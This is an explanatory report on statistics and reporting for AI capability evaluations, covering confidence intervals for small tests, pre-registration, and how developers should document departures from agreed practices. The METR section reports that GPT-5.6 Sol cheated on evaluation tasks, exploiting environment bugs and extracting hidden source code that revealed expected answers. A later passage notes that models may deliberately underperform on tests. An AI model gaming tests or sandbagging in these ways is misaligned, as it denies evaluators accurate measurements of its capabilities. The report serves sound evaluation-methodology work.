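UK AISI runs a test much like the intrusion test, but longer. "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours by the institute's estimate. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the whole range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished it in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

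The observed success rate doubled, from three in ten attempts to six in ten, but the exact 95 percent intervals, computed from the binomial distribution, overlap widely. They run from about 7 to 65 percent for the first checkpoint and from 26 to 88 percent for the second. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of successes and failures, gives a p-value of about 0.37. If both checkpoints had the same true rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37 percent of the time. The newer checkpoint would have needed to finish nine of its ten attempts for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

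That doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. Ten attempts are too few to reliably detect even a real doubling. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, evaluators would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text), so this would take a lot of computing.

AISI did give the number of attempts, which is enough to calculate these intervals. Its chart of completed steps also has a shaded band from the worst run to the best, but this is a poor substitute for a confidence interval because it tends to widen as evaluators add runs, while a confidence interval narrows. The institute ran some models ten times at the largest budget and others only five, so the bands aren't comparable across models. The number of steps in each run would be more useful. With those counts, outsiders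 could calculate the uncertainty in the gap between the first Mythos checkpoint, which averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16.

All these intervals concern one simulated network, so they account for chance variation between attempts but not for differences between networks. The first checkpoint couldn't finish the institute's only other range, "Cooling Tower", and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Two ranges are too few to estimate a success rate for small company networks in general, however many attempts evaluators run on each.

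A score of zero needs an interval too. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest rate that the failures leave plausible:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n} .$$

If a model fails all ten attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is about 26 percent. This bound is one-sided, with the whole 5 percent risk of error on the high side. The two-sided interval in the table below reaches 31 percent. To lower the one-sided bound to 5 percent, evaluators would need 59 failures and no successes.

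### Which formula works for small tests?

The simple formula fails when no attempt succeeds. After ten failures in ten attempts, $\hat p=0$, so the standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argued that evaluators should stop using the formula for small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. With few results, this approximation can be poor.

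Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, so that they knew the true success rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly on small tests. The Wilson interval, which uses a different formula for proportions, did well, as did Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with a starting assumption about which rates are plausible.

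| Result | Simple formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72–88% | 71–87% | 71–87% |
| 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 31–83% | 26–88% |
| 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 7–65% |
| 0 of 10 | 0–0% | 0–28% | 0–31% |

The exact interval is safe but usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Their main simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they changed the distribution, Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as those from the simple formula.

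For a score of 80 out of 100, though, the choice of formula moves the ends of the interval by about a point, while ignoring the groups of five moves them by about six. A team with limited time should identify which questions belong together before it considers the Wilson interval. Small tests with groups need both corrections, and in the simulations only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had correct coverage at every size.

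### What the 2026 guidance adds

Government guidance now treats uncertainty as a normal part of a result. The draft NIST AI 800-2 recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a power analysis, which calculates how large a difference the test could detect. It leaves evaluators to balance the number of questions and trials against their budget.

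A second publication, NIST AI 800-3, addresses which kind of accuracy a confidence interval is meant to describe. NIST's February 2026 announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simple formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but the interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty from the selection of questions, which is fixed for a given benchmark.

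NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of the questions along with the ability of the AI systems, using data on 22 language models. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. Data on agents are often more limited. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends Bayesian or similarly flexible methods when each agent has attempted few tasks. It also found that the results of several agent benchmarks were compatible with no real difference between the models, though a leaderboard without intervals would still rank them.

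An interval also needs a label explaining what it covers. Under the author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation (the spread of individual results) or a standard error (the uncertainty of the average). With 100 questions, the standard deviation is ten times as large as the standard error. If the source of variation isn't stated, readers could easily mistake an interval that covers repeated answers to the same questions for one that covers new questions.

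### When can evaluators leave the interval out?

Under the 27 practices, an evaluator who omits an uncertainty estimate should explain why. Being able to afford only one run doesn't justify the omission if the test has many separate tasks. One run through 500 tasks gives 500 results, and the team can calculate a standard error from them without running the test again.

After one success in a single attempt at a long task, the exact interval runs from 2.5 to 100 percent, so printing it adds almost nothing. But a single attempt can mislead badly. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. That case was chosen to make the point, and averages over many tasks vary much less. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified,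 a set of 500 software tasks. A model's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and it varied even at temperature 0. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis on the same benchmark, in which detecting a two-point gain took about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36.

A team with one costly attempt should therefore replace the interval with a plain statement of how many attempts it made, what the attempt cost, and how far the model got, and publish the log if that is safe. It can report the spread from repeated runs of a cheaper, similar task as a rough guide. It shouldn't use the single attempt to give a success rate or rank the model against another.

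Sometimes a test includes every task that matters. Suppose a hospital wants a model to write its 40 standard letters and tests it on all 40. There are no other letters, so the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about fixed, published benchmarks: a repeat would use the same problems, so the differences between them aren't sampling noise. The model's answers can still vary. If it gets letter $i$ right with probability $p_i$, and the hospital asks for each of the $m$ letters $K$ times, the standard error is

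$$SE_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K}} .$$

Suppose the model always gets 30 letters right and gets the other 10 right half the time. Its average is 87.5 percent, and with five attempts per letter, the confidence interval is about 84 to 91 percent. If the hospital had treated the letters as a sample from a larger set, the interval would have been about 80 to 95 percent.

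A complete set of tasks justifies a narrower confidence interval rather than none. Evaluators can leave out the interval only if the model and the scoring give the same result every time and the claim is limited to those tasks. They should repeat the test to check that the results are the same, since temperature 0 doesn't guarantee it. A developer that calls its 100 biology questions a complete set can't use the score to judge whether the model would help a beginner with a dangerous pathogen, because that judgment is about problems outside the test.

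Red teams often report a finding instead of a score, for example that a certain sequence of messages makes a model give instructions it should refuse. Such a report can omit the confidence interval, because one confirmed case proves that the failure is possible and an interval would add nothing to that claim. AISI used similar logic when it wrote that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Three successes support that wording without any estimate of the success rate.

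In place of an interval, a red team should give the exact model version and conditions, say how many times it tried the attack and how often it worked, and have someone else repeat the attack. If the team writes that the attack "usually" works, it needs to give a number. A report that the team found no serious weakness is harder to handle because red teamers pick their attacks deliberately, so the bound for ten failures doesn't tell readers how often a different attacker would succeed. Readers need to know how many people looked, for how long, and which kinds of attack they tried.

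The last reason is that the score is so far from any threshold that an interval couldn't change the decision. This can be true, but evaluators have to calculate the uncertainty to know. If a model fails all ten attempts, the one-sided upper bound on its success rate is 26 percent, which is still above a threshold of 25 percent. After 50 independent failures the bound is about 6 percent, and the reason holds. If the 50 failures instead came from ten networks, and runs on the same network tended to end the same way, they would provide little more evidence than ten independent failures, and the bound would rise back towards 26 percent.

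A developer can also build the margin into its rule. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 25 percent, it could accept at most seven completions in 50 independent runs, or 14 percent. Even then, the calculation accounts only for chance. An interval around the first result would not show whether a better scaffold would have tripled the model's success rate.

A developer that omits the full interval because a score is far from a threshold should instead report the one-sided bound, the number of independent tasks and a sentence on how hard it tried to bring out the model's best performance. This takes about two lines in a model report, and readers can compare the same bound with a different threshold.

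## What does pre-registration add, and why is it not part of the agreed floor?

A 95 percent confidence interval is valid only if the evaluators would have done the same analysis whatever the data showed. If they try several analyses and publish the one they like best, their intervals will miss the true value more than 5 percent of the time. Pre-registration lets readers check for this by comparing the report with a time-stamped plan that the evaluators deposited before they knew the results.

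*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts pre-registration from fields such as medicine and psychology for AI evaluations. Before they collect data, evaluators set their goals, choose a method, specify the analysis and register the plan. They can publish the plan, keep it private or share it with a trusted third party. At the end, they add a report that explains any deviations.

A plan can fix the design of the test, the analysis, and the result that would change a safety decision. In the intrusion test, the design includes the ten networks, the scaffold, the computing budget and the five runs per network. The analysis covers how the team counts complete runs and handles refusals and technical faults. The safety decision is whether to restrict access, which the developer has promised to do if the model completes at least 25 percent of the runs.

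Evaluators who fix only one of these keep a lot of freedom in the others. The intrusion team published a hash of its threshold and dated its scoring rubric, but it had no rule for runs in which the database server never started. There were six such runs, and the team could have defended several ways of handling them.

| Treatment of the faulty runs | Result | Does the developer restrict access? |
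|---|---|---|
| Count the six server faults as failures | 10 of 50 (20%) | No |
| Leave out the server faults | 10 of 44 (23%) | No |
| Leave out the server faults and the four refusals | 10 of 40 (25%) | Yes |
| Repair the faults and repeat the runs | 15 of 50 (30%) | Yes |

Repeating the runs was the best choice because it produced new information. But the team made that choice after seeing the first count, so it can't prove that it would have done the same if the count had been above the threshold. It could have proved this with one sentence in a registered plan.

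### The chance of a convenient result

Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and a developer compares them in five ways. It might include or exclude refusals, for example, or switch to a different grader. Each analysis has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, which means finding a difference that doesn't exist. If the five analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

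$$1-(1-0.05)^5\approx0.23 .$$

With 20 analyses, the chance rises to 64 percent. Real analyses of the same answers overlap, so the risk is usually smaller than these figures, but with five analyses it can be as high as 25 percent. A developer that plans all five can correct for this by testing each at the 1 percent level, which brings the combined risk for independent analyses back to about 5 percent. Readers can make the same correction only if they know how many analyses the developer tried.

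In a test for dangerous capability, the convenient result for the developer is usually that nothing has changed. Suppose the new model is more dangerous, and each analysis has an 80 percent chance of detecting this. A developer with one planned analysis gets a falsely reassuring result 20 percent of the time. If it can choose among five independent analyses, the chance that at least one is falsely reassuring is $1-0.8^5$, or 67 percent. The freedom to choose therefore does more harm here than in the usual example of a researcher looking for a discovery.

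### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

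| METR's treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The 270-hour estimate is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

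To see how the scoring rule can have such a large effect, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at day-long tasks. It cheats in 8 attempts, and of the other 12 it succeeds in 4 and fails in 8. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 33 percent if the evaluators discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 60 percent if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon would be longer than a day only under the last rule, because the other two put its success rate below 50 percent.

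METR had a rule of counting cheating attempts as failures before it tested the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also describes this as METR's normal practice, and notes that the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Because the rule already existed, that estimate should come first, and readers can treat the other two as checks on how much the rule matters. They also have little reason to suspect that METR picked the lowest number to please OpenAI.

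Some of the attempts that METR counted as failures may have been on tasks the model could have completed honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, and others on tasks it could complete only by cheating. No scoring rule can separate these cases, even one written in advance. To separate them, METR would have to close the loopholes and repeat the tasks. A pre-registered plan could have required this whenever the estimates under different rules differed by, for example, a factor of three.

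Evaluators also have to detect cheating before they can apply a rule to it, and METR said its result depended heavily on both steps. It also said that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. A useful plan would therefore specify the instructions, how reviewers will look for cheating, and who decides doubtful cases.

METR still reached a safety conclusion. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model departs from it. The conclusion may well be right, but readers would have more reason to trust it if METR had named in advance this fallback evidence and the scores that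 would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

An advance plan would also have helped because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of this review. If METR had filed a plan elsewhere, outsiders could at least have checked that the post covered everything METR had intended to report.

### What would have changed the conclusion?

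STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has a criterion on this last kind of commitment. To meet the minimum, a model report must state which results or other evidence could have significantly changed the developer's conclusion about risk. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered this interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues want to stop developers from changing how they interpret results after seeing them.

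Their model answer describes a fictional developer that sent its conditions to UK AISI and CAISI before testing. The developer would raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five conditions held:

- the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks
- it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points
- red teams get past its safeguards at least 40 percent of the time
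- internal testers find a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios
- more than half of an expert panel considers stronger safeguards necessary

Outsiders could check the first three conditions fairly easily. The last two depend on judgements that people make after seeing the results, so the developer could still influence the outcome, for instance through its choice of panel members. Even the condition on novices doesn't specify who counts as a novice or how long each one gets. STREAM's criterion covers the decision rule, and a developer can satisfy it without registering the design or the analysis.

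As worded, the criterion gives full credit for stating *whether* the developer registered its interpretation, so a developer that writes "we did not pre-register" seems to qualify. That fits a reporting standard, but it means full credit doesn't prove that anyone deposited a plan.

Even the minimum is of little use if no plausible result would meet the stated condition. If the company with the biology test had said that only a perfect score would change its mind, it would have satisfied the wording, but readers would have learned mainly that the test couldn't affect the release.

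### Why a skipped registration needs no explanation

On the 2026 Delphi panel, preregistering the design was only "trending" towards inclusion, and readiness checks that outsiders can verify remained contested. An evaluator who skips either has therefore not departed from the agreed floor, and the floor does not require them to explain the omission.

The same evaluator would not meet the requirements of other lists. Carro and colleagues include a time-stamped deposit among their protocol's minimum requirements. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a study that omits pre-registration and disclosure fails one of the principles even if its design supports its causal claim. UK AISI's statement for the international network is closer to the panel's position, since it expects evaluators to specify only their objective in advance.

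The organisers had preregistered their own literature review, and the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* described the panel study as "functionally a pre-registered protocol". The panel judged the separate question of whether every evaluator should have to preregister or explain why not.

The 27 practices include parts of a plan, such as the purpose of the test and the scoring rules. They mainly lack proof for outsiders that the evaluators wrote these parts before seeing the results. This also weakens the uncertainty estimates that the panel accepted, because readers can't tell whether the evaluators chose the analysis after seeing the scores.

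"Trending" suggests that the panel was not far from agreement and might have passed a narrower proposal. A full design for an agent test can take weeks to write, but the main measure, the rule for excluding runs and the threshold for a decision fit on one page. Those three items cover most of the choices that evaluators could adjust to favor a result. A revised list could put them to the panel separately.

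### Deadlines, exploration and secrecy

Time is probably the main practical obstacle. Carro and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't suit evaluations with very short timelines, and SecureBio, for example, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. But an evaluator that tests one model after another can register a standing plan for its usual tests and add a paragraph for each model, which it can often write before access begins. According to Carro and colleagues, UK AISI said in 2024 that it used pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

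Registration also makes evaluators do work earlier that they would have to do anyway. A team that specifies its analysis early may discover that it has too few tasks to support the comparison it wants, while there is still time to write more. The extra work is mainly keeping records throughout the evaluation, which may not be worthwhile for a quick internal check. Carro and colleagues consider their protocol most valuable when people will use the results as evidence, such as in an audit or a high-stakes decision, so a developer could sensibly register only the few tests that its release decision depends on.

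Exploratory work is harder to plan, because a red team doesn't know in advance which attacks will succeed. Carro and colleagues answer that registration doesn't forbid exploration and only shows which decisions came before the results. A red team can therefore explore without a plan, then register one to test what it finds. For example, if it discovers that a certain sequence of messages gets past the safeguards, it can register a plan to try the sequence on 50 new requests and report the success rate. Registering the plan before the test makes that rate more credible.

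Publishing a plan can reveal test questions to developers or help attackers. Evaluators can avoid this by depositing the plan less openly, though each way of doing so has a weakness.

| Form of deposit | Who can read the plan before the results | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public registration | Everyone | May reveal the test |
| Sealed deposit in a repository | Only the team | The team may never open it |
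| Published hash | Only the team | The team may publish several hashes and reveal only one plan |
| Registration with a government institute | The team and the institute | The public relies on the institute to report a mismatch |

A team that publishes hashes of five memos, each with a different threshold, can later reveal whichever memo suits the result. A public register with one numbered entry per evaluation would prevent this. A short memo can also be guessed from its hash. If outsiders guess that it says "restrict access at X percent", they can compute the hash for every whole number from 0 to 100 and find X. Adding a long random string to the memo before hashing it prevents such guessing.

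An institute can do more than a hash, because its staff can read the plan, object to a vague threshold and later compare the plan with the full results, but it needs enough staff to do this. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a four-level disclosure scale for safety research that involves hazards or trade secrets. Such a scale could help evaluators and institutes agree on which parts of a plan to publish.

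All of these deposits prove when a plan existed, but not that the team didn't yet know the results. A third-party evaluator can often show that it didn't know them by comparing the date of its plan with the day its access began. This is harder for a developer, which may already have run the same test on earlier versions of the model. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying at the outset which tests will track progress during development and which the team will reserve for the final model. For a release decision, the reserved tests are the ones to register.

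### How to report a deviation from the plan

Evaluators often have good reasons to change a plan. Carro and colleagues accept deviations if the evaluators can explain them clearly, and McCaslin and colleagues allow a changed interpretation if the report acknowledges it. A clear explanation should cover what the plan said, what the team did instead and why, what the team knew about the results when it made the change, and how the change affected the outcome. Readers need to know what the team had seen because a team that had seen no scores can't have changed the plan to improve them.

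Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give a detailed example of pre-registration in *Frontier Lag*. They audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models to find out how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available. They registered a protocol with the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research plans, and published hashes of some of the prompts they used to extract data. They record deviations in a separate register and also mention changes where they describe the affected method.

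| What they had planned | What they did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini extracts the data from the papers | DeepSeek V4 Flash extracted the data | Cost and coverage; the replacement cost about 7% as much per token |
| Compare positive and negative conclusions within the same paper | Did not run the analysis | Each paper had only one label for its conclusion, so there was nothing to compare |
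| Repeat the main tests against the best models available at moderate prices | Did not run the analysis | It required prices for 2022–2026, and they had notes only for April 2026 |

The change of model matters most because almost every figure in the audit depends on the extracted data. Gringras and Salahshoor checked the new model against other models and against papers that two people had coded by hand. These checks show whether the new model extracts data accurately. To judge the deviation, readers also need to know whether the switch came before or after the first results, and how the main findings compare under the two models. This comparison is possible because the planned model had already classified the corpus.

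The two analyses Gringras and Salahshoor didn't run are less worrying, since readers can verify the reasons. Without an explanation, readers might suspect that an omitted test had produced an unwelcome result. The researchers also left two planned variables out of their test of whether papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models. The test still failed to support that hypothesis, and they reported this, so the omission is less likely to look like an attempt to rescue it.

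One change brought the study closer to its plan. A database limit had cut off the original search at 76,940 records. Gringras and Salahshoor reran the search without the limit and found another 35,363, almost a third of the final pool. Even though nobody would object to a correction like this, it still belongs in the report because it could change the results.

The audit also shows that a registered plan guarantees little. Gringras and Salahshoor say they registered the study before posting the paper, but readers need the date of the first data extraction to know whether the plan also came before the results. One registered hypothesis was that researchers tend to test a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family is available. The study included only papers for which a stronger model existed, so the gap between the two models was bound to be positive. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge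 that this test can't demonstrate the effect.

Their plan also named the results that would count against their thesis. One was that fewer than 5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the tested models. The estimate was 52.5 percent, so the thesis passed easily, perhaps because the threshold was so low. The test for papers on models with an optional reasoning mode was more demanding. The thesis would have failed if at least half had disclosed whether the mode was on, but only 21.2 percent of the full texts did.

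The problem with Navaie's study is different, in that he rested a lot on a small sample. His registered plan called for at least 30 papers on AI alignment and two coders, but he reported a pilot with ten papers and one coder. None of the ten papers cited independent verification of its main claim, which gives a confidence interval of 0 to 27.8 percent for the share of papers that do. Navaie clearly labelled the pilot a partial implementation, but he still made this result the main empirical basis for his principle of independent verification.

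An entry for a deviation can be short. In the intrusion test, the team raised the limit on command output on the second day. With invented details, its entry could read:

> The plan limited command output to 200 lines. On day 2, after 20 runs with four successes, the team raised the limit to 2,000 lines because the logs showed that the model was missing information it needed. The team repeated those 20 runs and counted only the repeats, of which five succeeded. Counting the original 20 runs instead would have made the final result 14 of 50 rather than 15.

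Both totals are above the 25 percent threshold, so readers can see that the deviation didn't change the decision to restrict access.

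## How should a developer report a departure?

An evaluator may skip any of the 27 agreed practices, but it should name the practice and give a reason so that readers can decide how much the omission matters. It should explain deviations from its own plan in a similar way. An evaluator that follows its plan exactly can still depart from the list, because the plan may have omitted an agreed practice.

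### Why should the developer have to explain?

The argument for the norm has three premises:

- Readers often can't tell a step that the evaluators skipped from one they took but didn't report.
- Developers can gain from gaps that make their results look better.
- Some omissions have good reasons, so banning them all would be too strict.

Readers can investigate some gaps themselves. If a developer reports a public model's score on a public benchmark, anyone can rerun the test with ten prompts and see how much the score changes. They can't do this for the biology test, because the questions are private and the company may have tested a version it never released. The developer's other reports aren't much help either. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the context of the tests, from 0 (nothing) to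 2 (comprehensive). The averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a reader could not have used one to guess what a gap in another meant.

Developers have incentives to leave things out of their reports, but those incentives vary with the purpose of the test. McCaslin and colleagues collected examples from earlier work of gaps that made results look better, such as companies publishing results only for models with their safeguards already switched on. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable, which suits a developer testing for dangerous capabilities but not one advertising a coding model. Teams also leave things out without trying to look better. One expert told Staufer and colleagues that report writers say little about the evaluators because they are short of time or think the technical details are enough.

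A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a blank tells readers. Suppose 30 percent of developers got an unfavourable result from extra prompts, and 80 percent of those leave the field for prompts empty. Of the remaining developers, 40 percent leave it empty because they are in a hurry. The share of empty fields that hide an unfavourable result is then

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.4}\approx0.46 .$$

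Haste explained 54 percent of the blanks and the worst explanation was true of the other 46 percent, so a reader who assumed either one every time would often be wrong.

Readers could reasonably assume the worst about a developer's silence only if honest developers were free to answer, since every developer with a good answer would then hurry to give it. Some aren't free to, for example because their prompts show how to defeat the safeguards. If readers treated silence as guilt, these developers would have to accept a bad reputation or publish hazardous material. They can avoid both by giving a reason for withholding the answer.

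A developer can have good reasons for a departure other than secrecy. For example, an interval around a single long attempt adds almost nothing. Changing an established test can also improve it. For its 2025 report on the o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, with open-ended ones to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can make a test more valuable, but outsiders can follow them only if the developer documents them.

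The developer should explain a departure without waiting for readers to ask, because it already knows the reason and can write it once for everybody. This usually takes little work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Staufer and colleagues warn that fuller reporting could still be hard for small organisations and urgent tests. If a developer gives an outside evaluator four days of access, the evaluator should be able to keep its explanations short, and the developer should explain the deadline.

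A dishonest developer can invent a reason for a departure. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify what a report discloses, and note that other fields handle fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. But if a company writes that it tried only one prompt, a former employee or a regulator can later prove it wrong, which they couldn't do if the company had left the item blank. A bigger worry is that reasons may be true but useless. A later section covers the evidence that explanations turn into boilerplate.

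### From skipped steps to unsupported assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers do more than explain omissions. Barnett and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI. They want regulators to require any developer that uses evaluations to argue that a model is safe to publish the assumptions behind that argument and justify each one. Third-party experts would then review the justifications. The paper discusses three assumptions for tests of an existing model.

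| Assumption | What has to be true | An omission that would undermine it in the biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive threat modelling | The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm | They tested written questions but not photographs of failed cultures |
| Valid proxy task | A model that fails the test can't succeed at the dangerous task | Nobody checked whether people who fail the 100 questions can still do the laboratory work |
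| Adequate elicitation | The evaluators have brought out what the model can do | They tried one prompt and no search engine |

The last row shows why a good reason may not be enough. "We had no time for a second prompt" fully explains the omission, but the company's claim still depends on the assumption that a second prompt would have made no difference.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the elicitation assumption when the threat is misuse by people, because evaluators can give themselves advantages that the public won't have, such as fine-tuning and a model without safety training. They see no clear way to justify it when the threat is a model acting on its own, because evaluators then have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and the model may deliberately underperform. An evaluator could therefore follow all 27 practices, have no departures to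 explain, and still rely on an assumption it can't support.

Barnett and Thiergart also list seven assumptions behind forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous capability does. Under their proposal, regulators could halt development if a developer's justifications were inadequate. They argue that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so such a rule would probably stop a lot of frontier development. Readers who reject that consequence can still accept the narrower claim that evaluations are worth running even without justified assumptions, but that nobody should then draw conclusions about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

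Staufer and colleagues turned a similar idea into a form. An audit card can be a separate document or a section of a model report. It has six fields, which they drew from 25 earlier papers and refined in interviews with experts:

- who the auditors are
- what they tested
- how they tested it
- what access and resources they had
- how the developer chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work

The auditors also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. The 20 reports in the survey rarely gave this context. Only seven specified the evaluators' access or resources, and only three gave details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts.

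Under that survey's scoring rule, a report that discloses and justifies having no review of the evaluation earns the full two points for review, the same as a report that describes a thorough one. That is reasonable for a measure of openness, but it would be a mistake to rank evaluations by this score, because a reviewed evaluation is probably more reliable than an unreviewed one.

### Four meanings of an empty field

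Suppose the record of the biology test has an empty field for the human comparison group. The blank could mean any of four things.

| State | How it could arise | What the evaluator should write |
|---|---|---|
| Done and reported | The paper that introduced the test describes the human group | The result, with a pointer to the paper |
| Done but withheld | Experts took the test, but their answers contain hazardous details | What is missing, why, and who has seen it |
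| Not done | The company had no budget for experts | The reason, and what it compared the model with instead |
| Not applicable | The company claims only that the model improved on its predecessor | Why the claim doesn't need a human comparison |

"Done and reported" belongs in the table because evaluators often report a step in a different document. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find all the evidence in one place, so they don't give credit under STREAM for steps reported elsewhere. A model report that leaves out a human baseline doesn't meet the criterion, even if the original benchmark paper includes one.

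Existing formats merge these states in different ways. *AGENT-O* (2026), which proposes a format for describing AI agents in health care, classifies the reporting in 279 papers as present, partial, missing or not applicable. Its "missing" category does not distinguish steps that were never taken from those that were taken but withheld.

*AGENT-O* excludes "not applicable" papers before calculating its percentages. For runtime and architecture, it excludes 19 papers, and 220 of the remaining 260 (84.6 percent) have partial or missing information. This method is right when the label is accurate, but developers who grade themselves could exploit it. A developer that follows 18 of the 27 practices has a rate of 67 percent. If it relabels five of the nine it skipped as "not applicable", its rate rises to 18 out of 22, or 82 percent, although the evaluation hasn't changed. A developer therefore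 needs to give a reason for marking a practice "not applicable", just as it does for marking one "not done".

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has used such a form for years. When it introduced its paper checklist, NeurIPS (2021) said that authors could answer "no" to some questions and that reviewers should reward them for being open. A written justification was still optional in the NeurIPS (2022) guidelines. Authors now answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add one or two sentences of justification, even for "N/A" (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference rejects papers that lack the checklist and publishes the answers with accepted papers. ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for research on language technology, also accepts a negative answer with a proper justification.

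A "No" generally isn't grounds for rejection at NeurIPS, but it is more serious on some questions than on others. Authors may decline to release code unless it is central to the paper's contribution. But NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not take it well if a paper with experiments doesn't disclose enough for others to reproduce its main results. Even authors who tested a closed model should offer other researchers some way to verify the results. NeurIPS (2026) adds in its handbook that authors whose code isn't self-contained and executable must explain why, for example because it needs specialised hardware. Evaluators could likewise accept a missing file more easily than a missing description.

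The format has two weaknesses. The first is that "N/A" can mean either that the question is not applicable or that the information is not available, which are separate states in the table. The guidelines for individual questions partly correct this. For error bars, for example, "N/A" means that the paper has no experiments. The second is the sample excuse for leaving out error bars, that they would take too much compute. This can be a good reason when each result requires training a new model, but it is a poor one for a test with many questions, where a single run is enough to calculate them.

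### A statement in seven parts

An evaluator can explain a departure in seven parts. The list is a synthesis, and none of its sources sets out all seven.

1. The practice that the evaluators skipped
2. The results affected
3. The reason
4. When they made the decision, relative to seeing results
5. What they did instead
6. The likely direction and size of the effect on the conclusion
7. Who checked the explanation

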